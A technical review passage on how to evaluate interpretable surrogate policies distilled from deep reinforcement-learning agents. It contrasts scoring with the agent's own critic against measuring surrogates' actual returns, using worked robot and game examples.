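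The program is therefore the agent, so there is no other agent for it to misrepresent. This approach steers programs towards actions that the critics rate highly, although the paper says it steers them towards "actual high rewards". The critics keep learning from the program's experience, which gives them a chance to correct their mistakes, whereas a critic used after training is usually frozen.

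In the only test, the agent crosses a square to reach a goal and loses 10 points if it enters a forbidden area in the middle. Over five runs, the programs' returns were comparable to those of ordinary TD3. But two of the four programs printed in the paper tend to enter the forbidden area from the right. People can see this flaw in a plot of the program's moves but could miss it in an average return.

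*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) explains an existing agent with a method called EXPLAIN. The method records the agent's episodes once, along with the agent's estimated value for every action, and trains a linear model that assigns a probability to each action. Training maximizes the *advantage* of the model's actions, which is their value minus the value of the agent's own choice. This is self-estimated value loss with the sign reversed. A second term encourages a form of agreement by penalizing squared differences between the model's action probabilities and the agent's.

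The states come from the agent's runs, so the exact identity does not apply. EXPLAIN instead uses a lower bound, which states that the surrogate's return minus the agent's is at least the expected advantage minus a penalty for the difference between the policies. At a discount factor of 0.99, with rewards of at most 1 per step, no policy's return can exceed 100, but the bound multiplies the squared difference between the policies by 495,000, so a difference of 0.1 gives a penalty of 4,950. The experiments use far smaller weights, such as 0.01 for the pendulum task below, so the bound motivates the two terms but does not guarantee the result.

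The experiments compare this mixture with imitation alone. In one experiment, a DQN agent balances a pendulum using 100 actions, many of them designed to have the same effect. Adding the advantage term made the linear model's average return higher and more consistent, as expected when there is no point in copying the agent's exact action. In mountain car, imitation alone was enough. Dispoto and colleagues also distilled an agent that trades a financial asset. The resulting linear model followed a simple rule: buy when the best price has more units on offer to buy than to sell, and otherwise sell short. They report the rule's profit, which comes from price changes and does not depend on the agent's estimates, and note that it is profitable only without transaction costs.

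The third method uses the critic in a flawed way. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) divides the possible states into regions and fits one linear function to the agent's actions in each region. Each state belongs to the region whose central point is nearest. The method trains the functions on imitation error and uses the critic to choose where to add regions. According to the introduction, the critic can be used to judge "how much worse" the surrogate's actions are.

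The algorithm takes the states far enough from a region's centre, computes the critic's value for the surrogate's action in each, and places new regions where the values are lowest. It never subtracts the value of the agent's action, so it cannot tell whether a low value is due to the surrogate's choice or to the state itself.

Suppose the vacuum is stranded far from its dock, and the critic assigns a value of −4 to both the agent's action and the surrogate's. In another state, where the battery is full, the agent's action has a value of 1 and the surrogate's has 0.2. The surrogate makes its only mistake in the second state, but the method would add a region around the first.

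The same problem arises in the paper's goal-reaching task. The agent earns ten points for each unit of distance it moves toward the goal and another ten on arrival, so a state next to the goal has less reward left to collect than a distant one, however well the surrogate acts. In the paper's plot, boundaries between regions follow sudden changes in the agent's policy most noticeably near the goal. The ranking may favor states there because they are difficult, or only because they have little reward left. Subtracting the critic's value for the agent's action would show which, and the method already has everything needed to do this.

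Deproost and colleagues compared the critic's placement with random placement, in 20 runs per task.

| Task | Agent's return | Return, critic's placement | Return, random placement | Regions, critic's placement | Regions, random placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-reaching | 15.2 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Mountain car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 160.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
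| Two-legged walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 195.1 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

The critic's placement gave similar returns to random placement with about half to a third as many regions, and did better on the walker. Fewer regions are easier to read, but this doesn't prove that the critic's placement was good. The two versions never had the same number of regions, and random placement might have done as well with fewer.

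### Explanations that reproduce the agent's values

Researchers also use the agent's estimates to score explanations that are not surrogates. These explanations supply their own values, and the score measures how closely those values match the agent's.

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) trains extra models called influence predictors alongside the agent. Each learns from a single source of reward, such as the goal or a dangerous object, and estimates how strongly that source affects each state. When a user asks why the agent went up instead of down, the system compares the predictors' estimates along both routes. It might answer that the lower route passes dangerous blue obstacles and that going up "feels safer".

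The team tested faithfulness in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. For each state, they added up the predictors for positive rewards, subtracted those for negative ones and compared the result with the agent's value. The error averaged 3.13 percent over nine runs from different starting points.

This figure measures how closely the predictors match the agent's own value estimates, not how accurately they predict what the agent will earn. If the agent's critic overestimated every state by half, a perfect set of predictors would also overestimate every state by half. The low error is less surprising than it looks because the value of a total reward is the sum of the values of its parts, and the predictors learned from the agent's own experience with the same training method. The result shows that the parts add up to the agent's estimate, which is required for explaining the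 agent's expectations. Whether the upper route really is safer depends on how accurate those expectations are.

The team's other tests do not depend on the agent's values. In a simpler grid world, choosing the action with the best balance of positive and negative influence matched the agent's choice 72 percent of the time, and a classifier trained on the influences matched it 76 percent of the time. The team also asked 81 people to predict the agent's route. Both scored predictions were right for 85.7 percent of people who saw the explanations, 66.7 percent of those who saw the agent's average estimated value for each route, and 55.0 percent of those who saw no explanation. Only the difference between seeing the explanations and seeing none was statistically significant, and each group had only about 20 people.

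In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) score both values and actions. Their explanation is a graph in which each node groups similar states and each arrow is an action. Two critics estimate each node's future reward and its risk of breaking a safety rule. The score for each type of estimate is the error between the graph's estimates and those for the agent's policy in the underlying states.

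For an agent that steers around obstacles, the graph predicted the right action 63.4 percent of the time, with an error of 30.4 percent for reward and 44.5 percent for risk. According to the introduction, errors in risk stay below 33.5 percent even under attack, but only one of the five agents in this task had an error that low, and the worst had an error of 62.8 percent. That agent also had the lowest error for reward, 25.6 percent, although the graph predicted only 32.4 percent of its actions. A graph can therefore match an agent's reward estimates fairly well while predicting its actions poorly.

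These errors are differences between estimates, so they cannot show whether the risk estimates are right. The paper's attack experiment is better evidence. Shefin and colleagues forced the agent to take harmful actions in states that the graph marked as risky, and at an attack rate of 50 percent the agent's measured safety fell by about 72 percent. An equal number of attacks in randomly chosen states would show how much of that fall was due to the choice of states.

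### The objection that value weighting neglects fidelity

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, object that methods like VIPER optimize for reward when they should describe the agent. A small tree cannot copy everything the agent does, and VIPER uses the tree's limited size for high-stakes states. Where the stakes are low, the tree may act quite differently from the agent, and its rules then explain nothing about the agent's choice.

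They overstate this in their formal argument when they say that VIPER's loss does not explicitly model fidelity. That loss is a weighted count of mismatches, so a tree that always agrees with the agent has a loss of zero. The objection holds for trees too small to agree with the agent everywhere. It is even stronger against value loss as a final score, because a surrogate can have zero loss and still differ from the agent wherever the critic rates two actions equally.

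FIPE scores a surrogate by its return minus a penalty for differences between its action probabilities and the agent's. It keeps a new surrogate only if this score improves. The tests used small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with 10 training sessions per method and 20 games after each session. In one battle, where two weak units fight a strong one, VIPER's trees matched the agent only about 40 percent of the time.

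| Surrogate | Agreement, 3 against 3 | Games won | Agreement, 8 against 8 | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE support vector machine | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

Results from the smaller battle support the objection. VIPER's weights lowered agreement by almost 6 points compared with DAgger and barely increased wins, while FIPE's tree did better on both measures.

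The larger battle had a different problem. VIPER's tree agreed with the agent as often as DAgger's did but won almost no games. If the weights had sacrificed some agreement for more reward, it should have won more. Liu and colleagues suggest that many states had similar weights and that VIPER's resampling threw away useful examples. The agent's values may also help explain the result. The agent was trained with QMIX, a method for teams in which each unit has its own scores and another network combines them into an estimate for the whole team. A single unit's score is not an expected return, so if the weights came from those scores, they did not measure how much return a mistake would lose.

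## How the agent's errors enter the score

Value losses add up to the gap in return only when they are computed from true action values. Self-estimated value loss uses the critic's values instead, so the critic's errors become part of the score. Some of these errors cancel out, but others can reverse a ranking of surrogates.

### The error in one state

The critic's error on an action is its estimate minus the true value:

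$$e(s,a) = \hat{Q}(s,a) - Q(s,a)$$

A positive error means that the critic overrates the action. The true loss in a state is $\ell(s) = Q(s, \pi(s)) - Q(s, \hat{\pi}(s))$. Subtracting it from the self-estimated loss and grouping the terms by action gives:

$$\hat{\ell}(s) - \ell(s) = e(s, \pi(s)) - e(s, \hat{\pi}(s))$$

The distortion is the critic's error on the agent's action minus its error on the surrogate's action.

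Suppose a delivery robot at a junction can go left, wait or go right. Its critic estimates the values of these actions at 10, 9.5 and 8, so the robot goes left. The true values are 6, 0 and 9.

| Surrogate's action | Critic's value | True value | Critic's error | Self-estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 6 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 9.5 | 0 | +9.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Right | 8 | 9 | −1 | 2 | −3 |

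The score ranks the surrogate that goes left first, the one that waits second and the one that goes right last. By true loss, going right is best and waiting is worst. The formula gives a distortion of 4 − 9.5 = −5.5 for waiting, so the score understates the loss by 5.5 points. For going right, the distortion is 4 − (−1) = 5, so the score turns a gain of 3 into a loss of 2.

An error shared by all the actions cancels. If the critic rated each action exactly 100 points too high, every loss would still be right. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that uniformly inflated values also leave the agent's own preferences unchanged, so its policy should be no worse. Only errors that differ between actions distort the score. For instance, a critic that doubles every value doubles every loss, which preserves the ranking but not the amounts.

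This makes it hard to check the score by watching the agent. Someone who runs the robot from the junction many times will find that going left earns 6, not the estimated 10, but will learn nothing about the other two estimates. Correcting only the estimate for left makes the score worse, because the loss for waiting becomes 6 − 9.5 = −3.5, and waiting, the worst action, now looks better than the agent's choice.

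Small errors matter too when the losses are small. If every estimate is accurate to within 1 point, a loss can still be wrong by 2, because it is the difference between two estimates whose errors may have opposite signs. With such a critic, we can't tell whether a measured loss of 0.5 is real.

How much of the error cancels depends partly on where the actions lead. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) shows that a value estimate accumulates the critic's later inconsistencies, which are the gaps between its value at one step and the reward plus its discounted value at the next. At a discount factor of 0.99, an inconsistency of 0.1 at every step adds up to an error of 10. Two actions that soon bring the agent back to the same states share most of this error, so it cancels. Actions that lead to different parts of the environment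 may share little of it, and choices between such actions are often the ones that matter most.

### Why no surrogate can score better than the agent

If the agent always takes the action that its critic rates highest, then for any surrogate:

$$\hat{Q}(s, \pi(s)) = \max_a \hat{Q}(s,a) \ge \hat{Q}(s, \hat{\pi}(s))$$

The self-estimated loss is therefore zero or more in every state. The argument doesn't use true values, so it holds however inaccurate the critic is.

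At the junction, the surrogate that goes right earns 3 points more than the robot. Its loss could be negative only if the critic gave right a higher value than left, but then the robot would go right too. The score therefore can't reward a surrogate for correcting the agent's mistake.

Surrogates sometimes outperform their agents. In Qian and Zhao's two Atari games, the decision tree earned slightly more than the agent in three of six cases. One was the RoadRunner tree that disagreed with its DQN agent almost half the time. The agent's critic would assign each of those disagreements a loss of zero or more, even if the tree had doubled the agent's return.

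Dispoto and colleagues call the surrogate's expected advantage over the agent a "disadvantage" because they consider the agent an expert. When the values come from a DQN agent's own critic, the term is accurate however well or badly the agent performs.

The argument does not cover agents that choose partly at random or have a separate actor. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* points out that a partly random agent's most probable action need not be its most valuable one, so a version that always takes the most probable action may do better or worse than the agent. Suppose the robot goes left 80 percent of the time and waits otherwise. The critic's average value for this behaviour is 9.9, so a surrogate that always goes left has a loss of −0.1. The loss is negative only for choices that the critic values above the agent's behaviour. Going right would still have a loss of 1.9.

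### Overrating the chosen action

An agent that picks the highest estimate tends to pick an action whose estimate is too high. Suppose three actions are all worth 5 and the critic's errors are random, spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 5.5. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that with $m$ such actions, the highest estimate is too high by $(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average.

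In this state no choice is better than another, so every surrogate has a true loss of zero. The self-estimated loss is different. The errors average out to zero over all the actions, so the critic must underrate the unchosen ones, by $1/(m+1)$ on average. If the surrogate picks one of those without regard to the errors, its expected loss is:

$$\frac{m-1}{m+1} + \frac{1}{m+1} = \frac{m}{m+1}$$

The figure is 0.75 with three actions and about 0.95 with RoadRunner's 18 actions. The score penalizes the surrogate for a difference that exists only in the critic.

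The highest estimate can be too high even if the errors aren't random. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that if all $m$ actions have the same true value, and the errors sum to zero with a mean square of $C$, the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. For example, if the errors are +1, +1, +1 and −3, then $C$ is 3 and the highest estimate is 1 too high, which is exactly this minimum.

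Such near-ties occur in practice. In Dispoto and colleagues' pendulum task, roughly four of the 100 actions produce almost the same push, so any difference between their estimated values is almost entirely error. Training on the critic's values still improved the surrogate's return, which suggests that these errors were not large enough to hide the real differences between pushes.

Training can also spread an error from one state to another. A DQN critic learns an action's value from the reward plus its own highest estimate for the next state, discounted. This is called bootstrapping. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that taking the maximum selects overestimates, and bootstrapping then passes them back to earlier states.

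Actor-critic agents have the same bias, although their actors move towards higher estimates in small steps instead of picking the maximum. In their proof, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger compare the actor's real update with an imaginary one that follows the true values. If the steps are small enough, the critic rates the real update at least as highly as the imaginary one, even though the imaginary one has the higher true value. So unless the critic underrates the imaginary update on average, its estimate for the real one is at least as high as the true value, and usually higher. They warn of a feedback loop in which the critic overrates a poor action, the actor takes it more often, and the next update reinforces it.

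This bias usually inflates the loss and so favours the agent. Waiting at the junction is an exception. The critic overrates waiting by more than it overrates left, but not by quite enough for the robot to choose it.

### Guesses about actions the agent never tries

When the surrogate and the agent choose different actions in a state, the loss depends on the critic's value for an action the agent does not take there. The agent may or may not have tried that action while exploring during training. *For SALE* (2023) calls the estimate for an action missing from the data "effectively a guess". Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistake extrapolation error and note that an estimate can be arbitrarily bad without enough similar data.

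An agent that is still learning can correct a guess that is too high, because it takes the action and sees the result. If the delivery robot kept learning, its estimate for left would fall to 6. It would then try waiting, find that this earns nothing, and go right. The errors in the example therefore fit an agent that has stopped learning, or one that learned from a fixed set of data and could not test its guesses.

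A guess that is too low can persist despite further learning. Suppose the critic had rated right at 5 instead of 8. Once the estimates for left and wait had fallen to 6 and 0, the robot would settle on left. Unless it explored at random, it would never discover that right is worth 9. A surrogate that went right would have a self-estimated loss of 1, although it would gain 3 points.

Continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, leave more room for bad guesses. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compared the actions in standard logged datasets with the actions rated highest by critics trained on those datasets. The logged actions had an average size of about 0.6 to 0.8, while the top-rated ones almost always lay at the limit of the permitted range, beyond the data. A linear surrogate can easily produce such extreme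 actions, since its output keeps growing as its inputs do. If the agent's actor stays closer to the data, the critic may score the surrogate above the agent without good reason.

Some training methods push the error in the opposite direction. *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes several earlier methods that deliberately underestimate the value of unfamiliar actions. This is sensible for an agent that can't test its guesses, but it makes the critic give surrogates worse scores. If such a method lowered the robot's estimate for going right from 8 to 2, the loss for that action would rise from 2 to 8. The same surrogate in the same environment would score much worse only because the engineers had trained the agent more cautiously.

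### States that only the surrogate reaches

The losses add up to the gap in return only if they are measured in states the surrogate visits, but the critic learned mostly from states the agent visits. The score therefore relies on the critic's estimates where the critic has had the least training.

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested a DQN agent in familiar and unfamiliar states of Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The agent's value estimates were close to its actual returns in the states it normally reached, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. In unfamiliar states, it consistently overestimated its returns.

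The team measured how much the critic overrated the agent's own action. If it overrated every other action by the same amount, the errors would cancel and the losses would still be correct. But the agent's behaviour suggests that the errors were uneven. When the game began at a random position, the agent mostly stood still and often ended the episode without scoring. Another agent, trained from random positions, earned 90 percent of the original agent's normal score, so good moves were available and the original agent's critic did not rate them highest.

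*State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) found that a critic in a simulated roundabout gave similar values to familiar states and to new combinations of familiar elements, although actual returns in the new combinations could be quite different. The critic was trained with a method that deliberately lowers value estimates for unfamiliar actions. *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* notes that such methods overlook the errors caused by unfamiliar states.

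A surrogate that drifts off course can therefore score well. Its real losses grow as it enters states that the agent handles badly or has never seen, but the critic may still assign similar, high values to both policies' actions.

### Training and scoring with the same critic

The problem gets worse when the surrogate is trained with the same critic that later scores it. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe the underlying fault in Q-learning, which uses the same values to select and evaluate actions, and so favours actions that those values overrate. Training a surrogate to minimize self-estimated loss likewise favours actions with high estimates, even when the estimates are high only because the critic is wrong, and the same error then enters the score.

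Suppose a surrogate for the delivery robot is too simple to go left at this junction without making mistakes elsewhere, so it must either wait or go right.

| How the surrogate chooses | Self-estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| At random between wait and right | 1.25 on average | 1.5 on average |
| By training on the critic's values (waits) | 0.5 | 6 |
| By training on true values (goes right) | 2 | −3 |

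For the random surrogate, the score is nearly right, because the distortions of −5.5 and +5 almost cancel. Training on the critic's values more than halves the self-estimated loss, so the training appears to have worked if one looks only at the score, but the true loss quadruples.

When someone trains several surrogates and keeps the one with the best score, that surrogate also tends to look better than it is. Suppose ten trees have equal true losses, and their scores contain independent errors drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. On average, the lowest score will be 9/11, or about 0.82, below the true loss. With 100 trees, the average gap is 0.98.

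How much the critic's errors affect a method depends on how the method uses the critic. In VIPER, by Bastani and colleagues, the critic only sets the weights of states, so a bad estimate wastes part of the tree's limited size but doesn't change the action the tree is taught. In Dispoto and colleagues' method, the linear model can learn to prefer an action that the critic overrates, although the imitation penalty limits this. Both teams tested their surrogates by running them, which would reveal such a failure, whereas reporting only the training loss would hide it.

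### When the agent's estimates are the right evidence

The best defence of self-estimated value loss is that people often want to know what the agent takes to be at stake, and the agent's own estimates are the right evidence for that even when they are wrong. The robot goes left because its critic rates left at 10, wait at 9.5 and right at 8. The true values, 6, 0 and 9 respectively, played no part in the choice, and a reader who relied on them would predict that the robot goes right.

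The loss of 0.5 for waiting also shows that the robot barely prefers going left, so a slight change in its sensor readings could make it wait instead. The true loss of 6 measures how much worse waiting would be, but not how likely the robot is to wait. Someone who inspects the robot needs both numbers, and the gap between them is a reason to worry about this junction.

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) explains an agent's choice by working out which future states the agent expects each action to lead to, then subtracting the expectations for the second-best action from those for the best. The paper tests these expectations by checking that they reproduce the agent's own action values. This is the right test for an account of what the agent expects, but not for an account of what will happen.

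Beechey and colleagues' distinction between predictions and outcomes supports this defence. But an earlier paper on the same approach, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), also shows the defence's limit. The paper calculates how much each feature of a state contributes to the agent's value function, and concludes that the result explains the value function's predictions rather than the agent's performance.

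The defence is strongest for a DQN agent, whose estimates directly determine its actions. In an actor-critic agent, the critic guides the actor during training, but the trained actor can choose actions without it. The critic's values show what shaped the agent's behaviour but may not match its present preferences. If the actor prefers an action to which the critic assigns a lower value, the loss does not reliably predict even what the agent will do.

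The mistake is to read the score as a measure of results, such as by taking the loss of 0.5 to mean that waiting would lose half a point. The same confusion occurs outside reinforcement learning. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted simple surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers. In several cases, surrogates that closely matched the network predicted the real data less well than linear models trained directly on that data, so a close match was not evidence that the surrogate had captured what made the network useful.

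Even a perfectly accurate critic may not measure the result that people care about. Qian and Zhao's Atari agents learned from rewards clipped to −1, 0 or 1, a common way to stabilize training. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet and a piece of fruit then give the same reward, although the fruit is worth more points. A surrogate that chose a pellet over the fruit could show no loss by the critic's values and still finish with a lower game score.

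## Running the surrogate

Running a surrogate measures the reward it earns without relying on the critic, so the critic's errors cannot affect the result. The tester runs the agent and the surrogate from the same starting states, adds up the rewards in each episode and compares the two averages. The difference needs a confidence interval because it can be affected by chance.

### How many episodes a comparison needs

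Let $d_i$ be the agent's return from starting state $i$ minus the surrogate's. If $\bar{d}$ is the average of $n$ such differences and $s_d$ is their standard deviation, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the true gap is:

$$\bar{d} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the mountain car agent loses one point per time step until it reaches the hilltop. Its average return over 100 episodes was −154.05, with a 95 percent interval of ±0.79, which implies a standard deviation of about 4 points across single episodes. If a surrogate's returns vary as much, each policy needs the following number of episodes.

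| Aim | Unrelated starting states | Same starting states, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the gap to within 1 point | 123 | 25 |
| Measure the gap to within half a point | 492 | 99 |
| Detect a true gap of 1 point in 80 percent of tests | 252 | 51 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many episodes. Running both policies from the same starting states saves so many episodes because some starts are hard for any policy, and that part of the variation cancels when one policy's result is subtracted from the other's. The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, and it will be lower if the two policies soon start to behave differently.

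The paper reports a separate interval for each controller and notes which ones overlap, as the agent's and the best soft tree's do. Overlap is weak evidence of a tie, because two intervals of ±0.79 overlap whenever the averages are less than 1.58 apart, but the interval for the difference is only ±1.12, even with unrelated starting states. A gap of 1.3 points would therefore be statistically significant even though the intervals overlap.

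Some comparisons are reported without a confidence interval. Bastani and colleagues distilled an agent that controls half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, into a tree that earned 4,014 points against the agent's 4,189. If both figures were averages over 50 episodes, the number used for the team's Pong agent, the gap of 175 would be distinguishable from chance only if single returns had a standard deviation below about 450. Either way, the tree is probably a decent replacement for the agent, but with 9,757 nodes it is too large to explain much.

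Checking the interval after every episode and stopping as soon as it excludes zero makes a false difference more likely, because each check is another chance to find one by luck. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes a test for robot policies that allows repeated checking. It stops early when one policy is clearly better and runs longer when the two are close. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests from success rates to more informative measures.

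These tests look for a difference, but showing that a surrogate is a close copy requires evidence that the difference is small. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a test of ten episodes would miss most differences. The tester should choose a tolerance in advance, say 2 points, and accept the surrogate only if the whole interval for the difference lies within it.

### Changing one action at a time

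A gap in return does not show which decisions caused it. To find out, the tester can return a simulator to a chosen state, take the surrogate's action once and let the agent choose every action after that. The average return over many such runs estimates the true value of the surrogate's action. Repeating this with the agent's own action and subtracting gives an estimate of the true loss:

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i(s, \pi(s)) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i(s, \hat{\pi}(s))$$

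Here $G_i(s,a)$ is the return from run $i$ when the first action in $s$ is $a$. The critic's estimate is meant to approximate this same quantity, so the two can be compared directly.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that a policy that always takes the same action in a state produces no evidence about the other actions. The tester therefore has to force the surrogate's action.

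The robot vacuum shows how many runs one state can need. If it cleans on a low battery, its discounted return is 1 with 70 percent probability and −3.5 otherwise. If it charges first, its return is always 0.9. With 100 runs per action, the estimated loss for charging is about −1.25, give or take 0.4. The critic's figure of 0.1 is far outside that range and has the wrong sign. With only four runs, the battery has a 24 percent chance of lasting every time. Cleaning then appears to be worth 1, and the estimated loss is 0.1, the same as the critic's figure.

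*Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) judged the actions of a language-model agent that repairs an emulated computer network. The test resumed the agent four times from each of the recorded states before and after an action, and compared how often it went on to fix the network. Of 102 actions, 75 scored zero, including all 19 that a separate measure had marked as harmful. The paper suggests that the outcome was almost settled by the time these actions occurred. If so, many of the zeros may be correct, because another mistake makes no difference to an agent that is going to fail anyway. But four runs can measure a success rate only in steps of 25 percentage points, so the test could easily miss small losses.

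More runs give a more precise reference. *VinePPO* (2024) ran 256 continuations from each intermediate step of a language model's reasoning and compared the average result with the critic's estimate. At best, about 65 percent of the critic's estimates were within 0.05 of this reference. Even with 256 runs, the reference has a margin of error of about ±0.06 where the true chance of success is one half, so a perfect critic's estimate would differ from it by more than 0.05 about one time in nine. This noise is too small to explain the critic's errors, which included rating nearly hopeless states as good.

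Each run should continue to the end of the episode, or at least until any remaining reward is too small to matter. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes a shortcut for long episodes in planning, which is to stop each run early and estimate the remaining reward with the value function. This works if the value function is accurate, but in a test of the critic, it would make the results depend on the estimates that the test is supposed to check.

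If the states come from the surrogate's own runs, the true losses over an episode add up to the gap in return, so a tester who has measured both can check one against the other. States where the two policies agree need no runs, since their loss is zero. With 200 sampled states, 90 percent agreement and 100 runs per action, the test takes 4,000 partial episodes instead of 40,000. *TPPO* (2026) reduces the work differently, by estimating values at only a few fixed points along a language model's response. This shows how the value changed between those points, but not which single choice changed it.

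### Comparing measured values across many states

*Designing Interpretable Approximations* uses runs to compare the agent and surrogate as a whole. The team placed an even grid over the possible states, ran each controller from every point and recorded the returns. There were 400 starting points for mountain car and 625 for cart-pole. If $V_\pi(s)$ and $V_{\hat{\pi}}(s)$ are the measured returns of agent and surrogate from state $s$, and $m$ is the number of starting points, the error is:

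$$\text{error} = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s}\left(V_\pi(s) - V_{\hat{\pi}}(s)\right)^2}}{\max_s |V_{\hat{\pi}}(s)|}$$

The surrogate chooses every action in its own runs, so this test compares two complete policies and does not isolate single decisions. The test is not circular, because it uses only measured returns. But in mountain car, the error of ordinary decision trees rose slightly as they grew deeper. Their agreement with the agent also rose, and from a depth of seven they matched or slightly exceeded its return.

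The formula may help explain this in two ways. It squares the differences, so it penalizes a surrogate as much for doing better than the agent from some state as for doing worse. The even grid also includes starting points that never occur in ordinary episodes, so a tree could improve in ordinary episodes while its error grew elsewhere.

Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024), in *CrystalBox*, use measured returns to test explanations that predict future returns. One of their agents chooses the quality of each chunk of a streamed video. When an operator asks why the agent chose medium quality over high, CrystalBox predicts the future return of each option, split into picture quality, changes in quality and stalling. The predictions might show that high quality would probably make the video stall.

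A separate model, trained on the agent's runs, makes the predictions. In some runs the agent chooses every action. Others begin with an exploratory action before the agent takes over, so the model also learns about actions the agent would not normally choose. The model takes in the agent's internal representation of the state but learns from the actual rewards in those runs.

Patel and colleagues tested the model by replaying recordings of network conditions that they had kept out of training. They measured the squared error between predicted and observed returns, separately for actions the agent took and actions it did not. CrystalBox had lower errors than two methods that simulate possible futures from old recordings. This held for all three parts of the return, for both kinds of action, and for a second agent that controls how fast a computer sends data.

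This is a stronger test than checking predictions against the agent's value estimates, as Alabdulkarim and colleagues did, because a mistake shared by the predictions and the estimates can't produce a good score. But it tests a different claim. Patel and colleagues say such explanations show the future as the controller sees it, while their model predicts what will happen. If the agent chose high quality because it wrongly expected no stalling, CrystalBox could correctly predict a stall without revealing that expectation.

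Nobody has a good model of how internet conditions will develop, so the simulator replays recorded conditions, which do not respond to the agent's actions. Each replay also shows only one possible future, so even a perfect prediction of the average would have some error.

### Disturbing the steps that an explanation marks as important

Some explanations identify the moments in an episode that mattered most, rather than predicting actions or returns. A tester can check such an explanation by interfering at those moments and measuring how much the reward changes. In *EDGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues proposed the version of this test that later work adopted.

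*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) applied the surrogate to 500 recorded episodes per agent. The explanation ranks the steps of an episode, and the tester picks the continuous stretch that contains the most important ones. The agent plays normally up to that stretch, takes random actions throughout it, and then resumes normal play. If the explanation has found the right moments, the reward should change a lot.

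Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, give the score as:

$$\log\frac{d}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{L}$$

Here $d$ is the average change in reward, $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible change, $l$ is the length of the disturbed stretch and $L$ is the length of the episode. If disturbing 20 steps out of 200 causes half the largest possible change, the score is log 5, or about 1.6. If it takes 40 steps to cause the same change, the score is about 0.9. The second term stops an explanation from scoring well just by marking most of the episode as important.

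Cheng and colleagues note in their survey that the test also works in reverse, since disturbing the unimportant steps should change little. StateMask does this by training a second network to replace as many of the agent's actions as it can with random ones while keeping the reward the same. Across ten games, the agents' average reward changed by a mean of 5.2 percent and at most 15 percent.

A large change shows that the agent's choices at those steps affect the result, but not how much a particular surrogate would lose there, because a surrogate's mistakes are rarely random. A tester can measure that loss by using the surrogate's actions instead of the random ones. This captures the combined loss from several of its choices in a row, including mistakes that do harm only in combination.

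The direction of the change also matters. StateMask's random action always differs from the agent's, so a vacuum that chose cleaning over charging, its only other option, would go to charge instead, and its return would rise. A tester who looked only for losses would miss the state where the vacuum most needs correcting. Cheng and colleagues also warn that the effects of helpful and harmful steps in the same episode can cancel out.

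### What an average return misses

When a task has several optimal policies, they typically visit different states or take different actions (*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, 2025). Networks trained for the same paper behaved identically but differed internally, so even a perfect match in behaviour does not show that a surrogate works the same way as the agent.

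*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* describes two decision trees for a three-dimensional navigation task. One needed 68 decision nodes to copy the best policy in every state. The other, which was optimized for return without any agent to imitate, earned just as much with 7. Average return cannot distinguish the two trees, although only the first is guaranteed to describe what the best policy does.

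Trees can even earn a better return when they aren't trained to imitate the agent. In a 12 by 12 grid of slippery ice with holes, the researchers limited trees to three levels of questions and scored them so that random play earned 0 and the best possible policy earned 1. VIPER's trees scored 0.19 on average, and trees optimized directly for return scored 0.68. VIPER had used part of its small tree to copy the agent's moves in an area that the agent often visited but the tree almost never reached. A higher score is therefore not evidence that a tree resembles the agent.

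Averages also hide rare failures. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* partly addresses this by reporting both the average return and the share of episodes in which its tree keeps its balance for all 1,000 steps. But a failure that never occurs during testing will not show up in either number.

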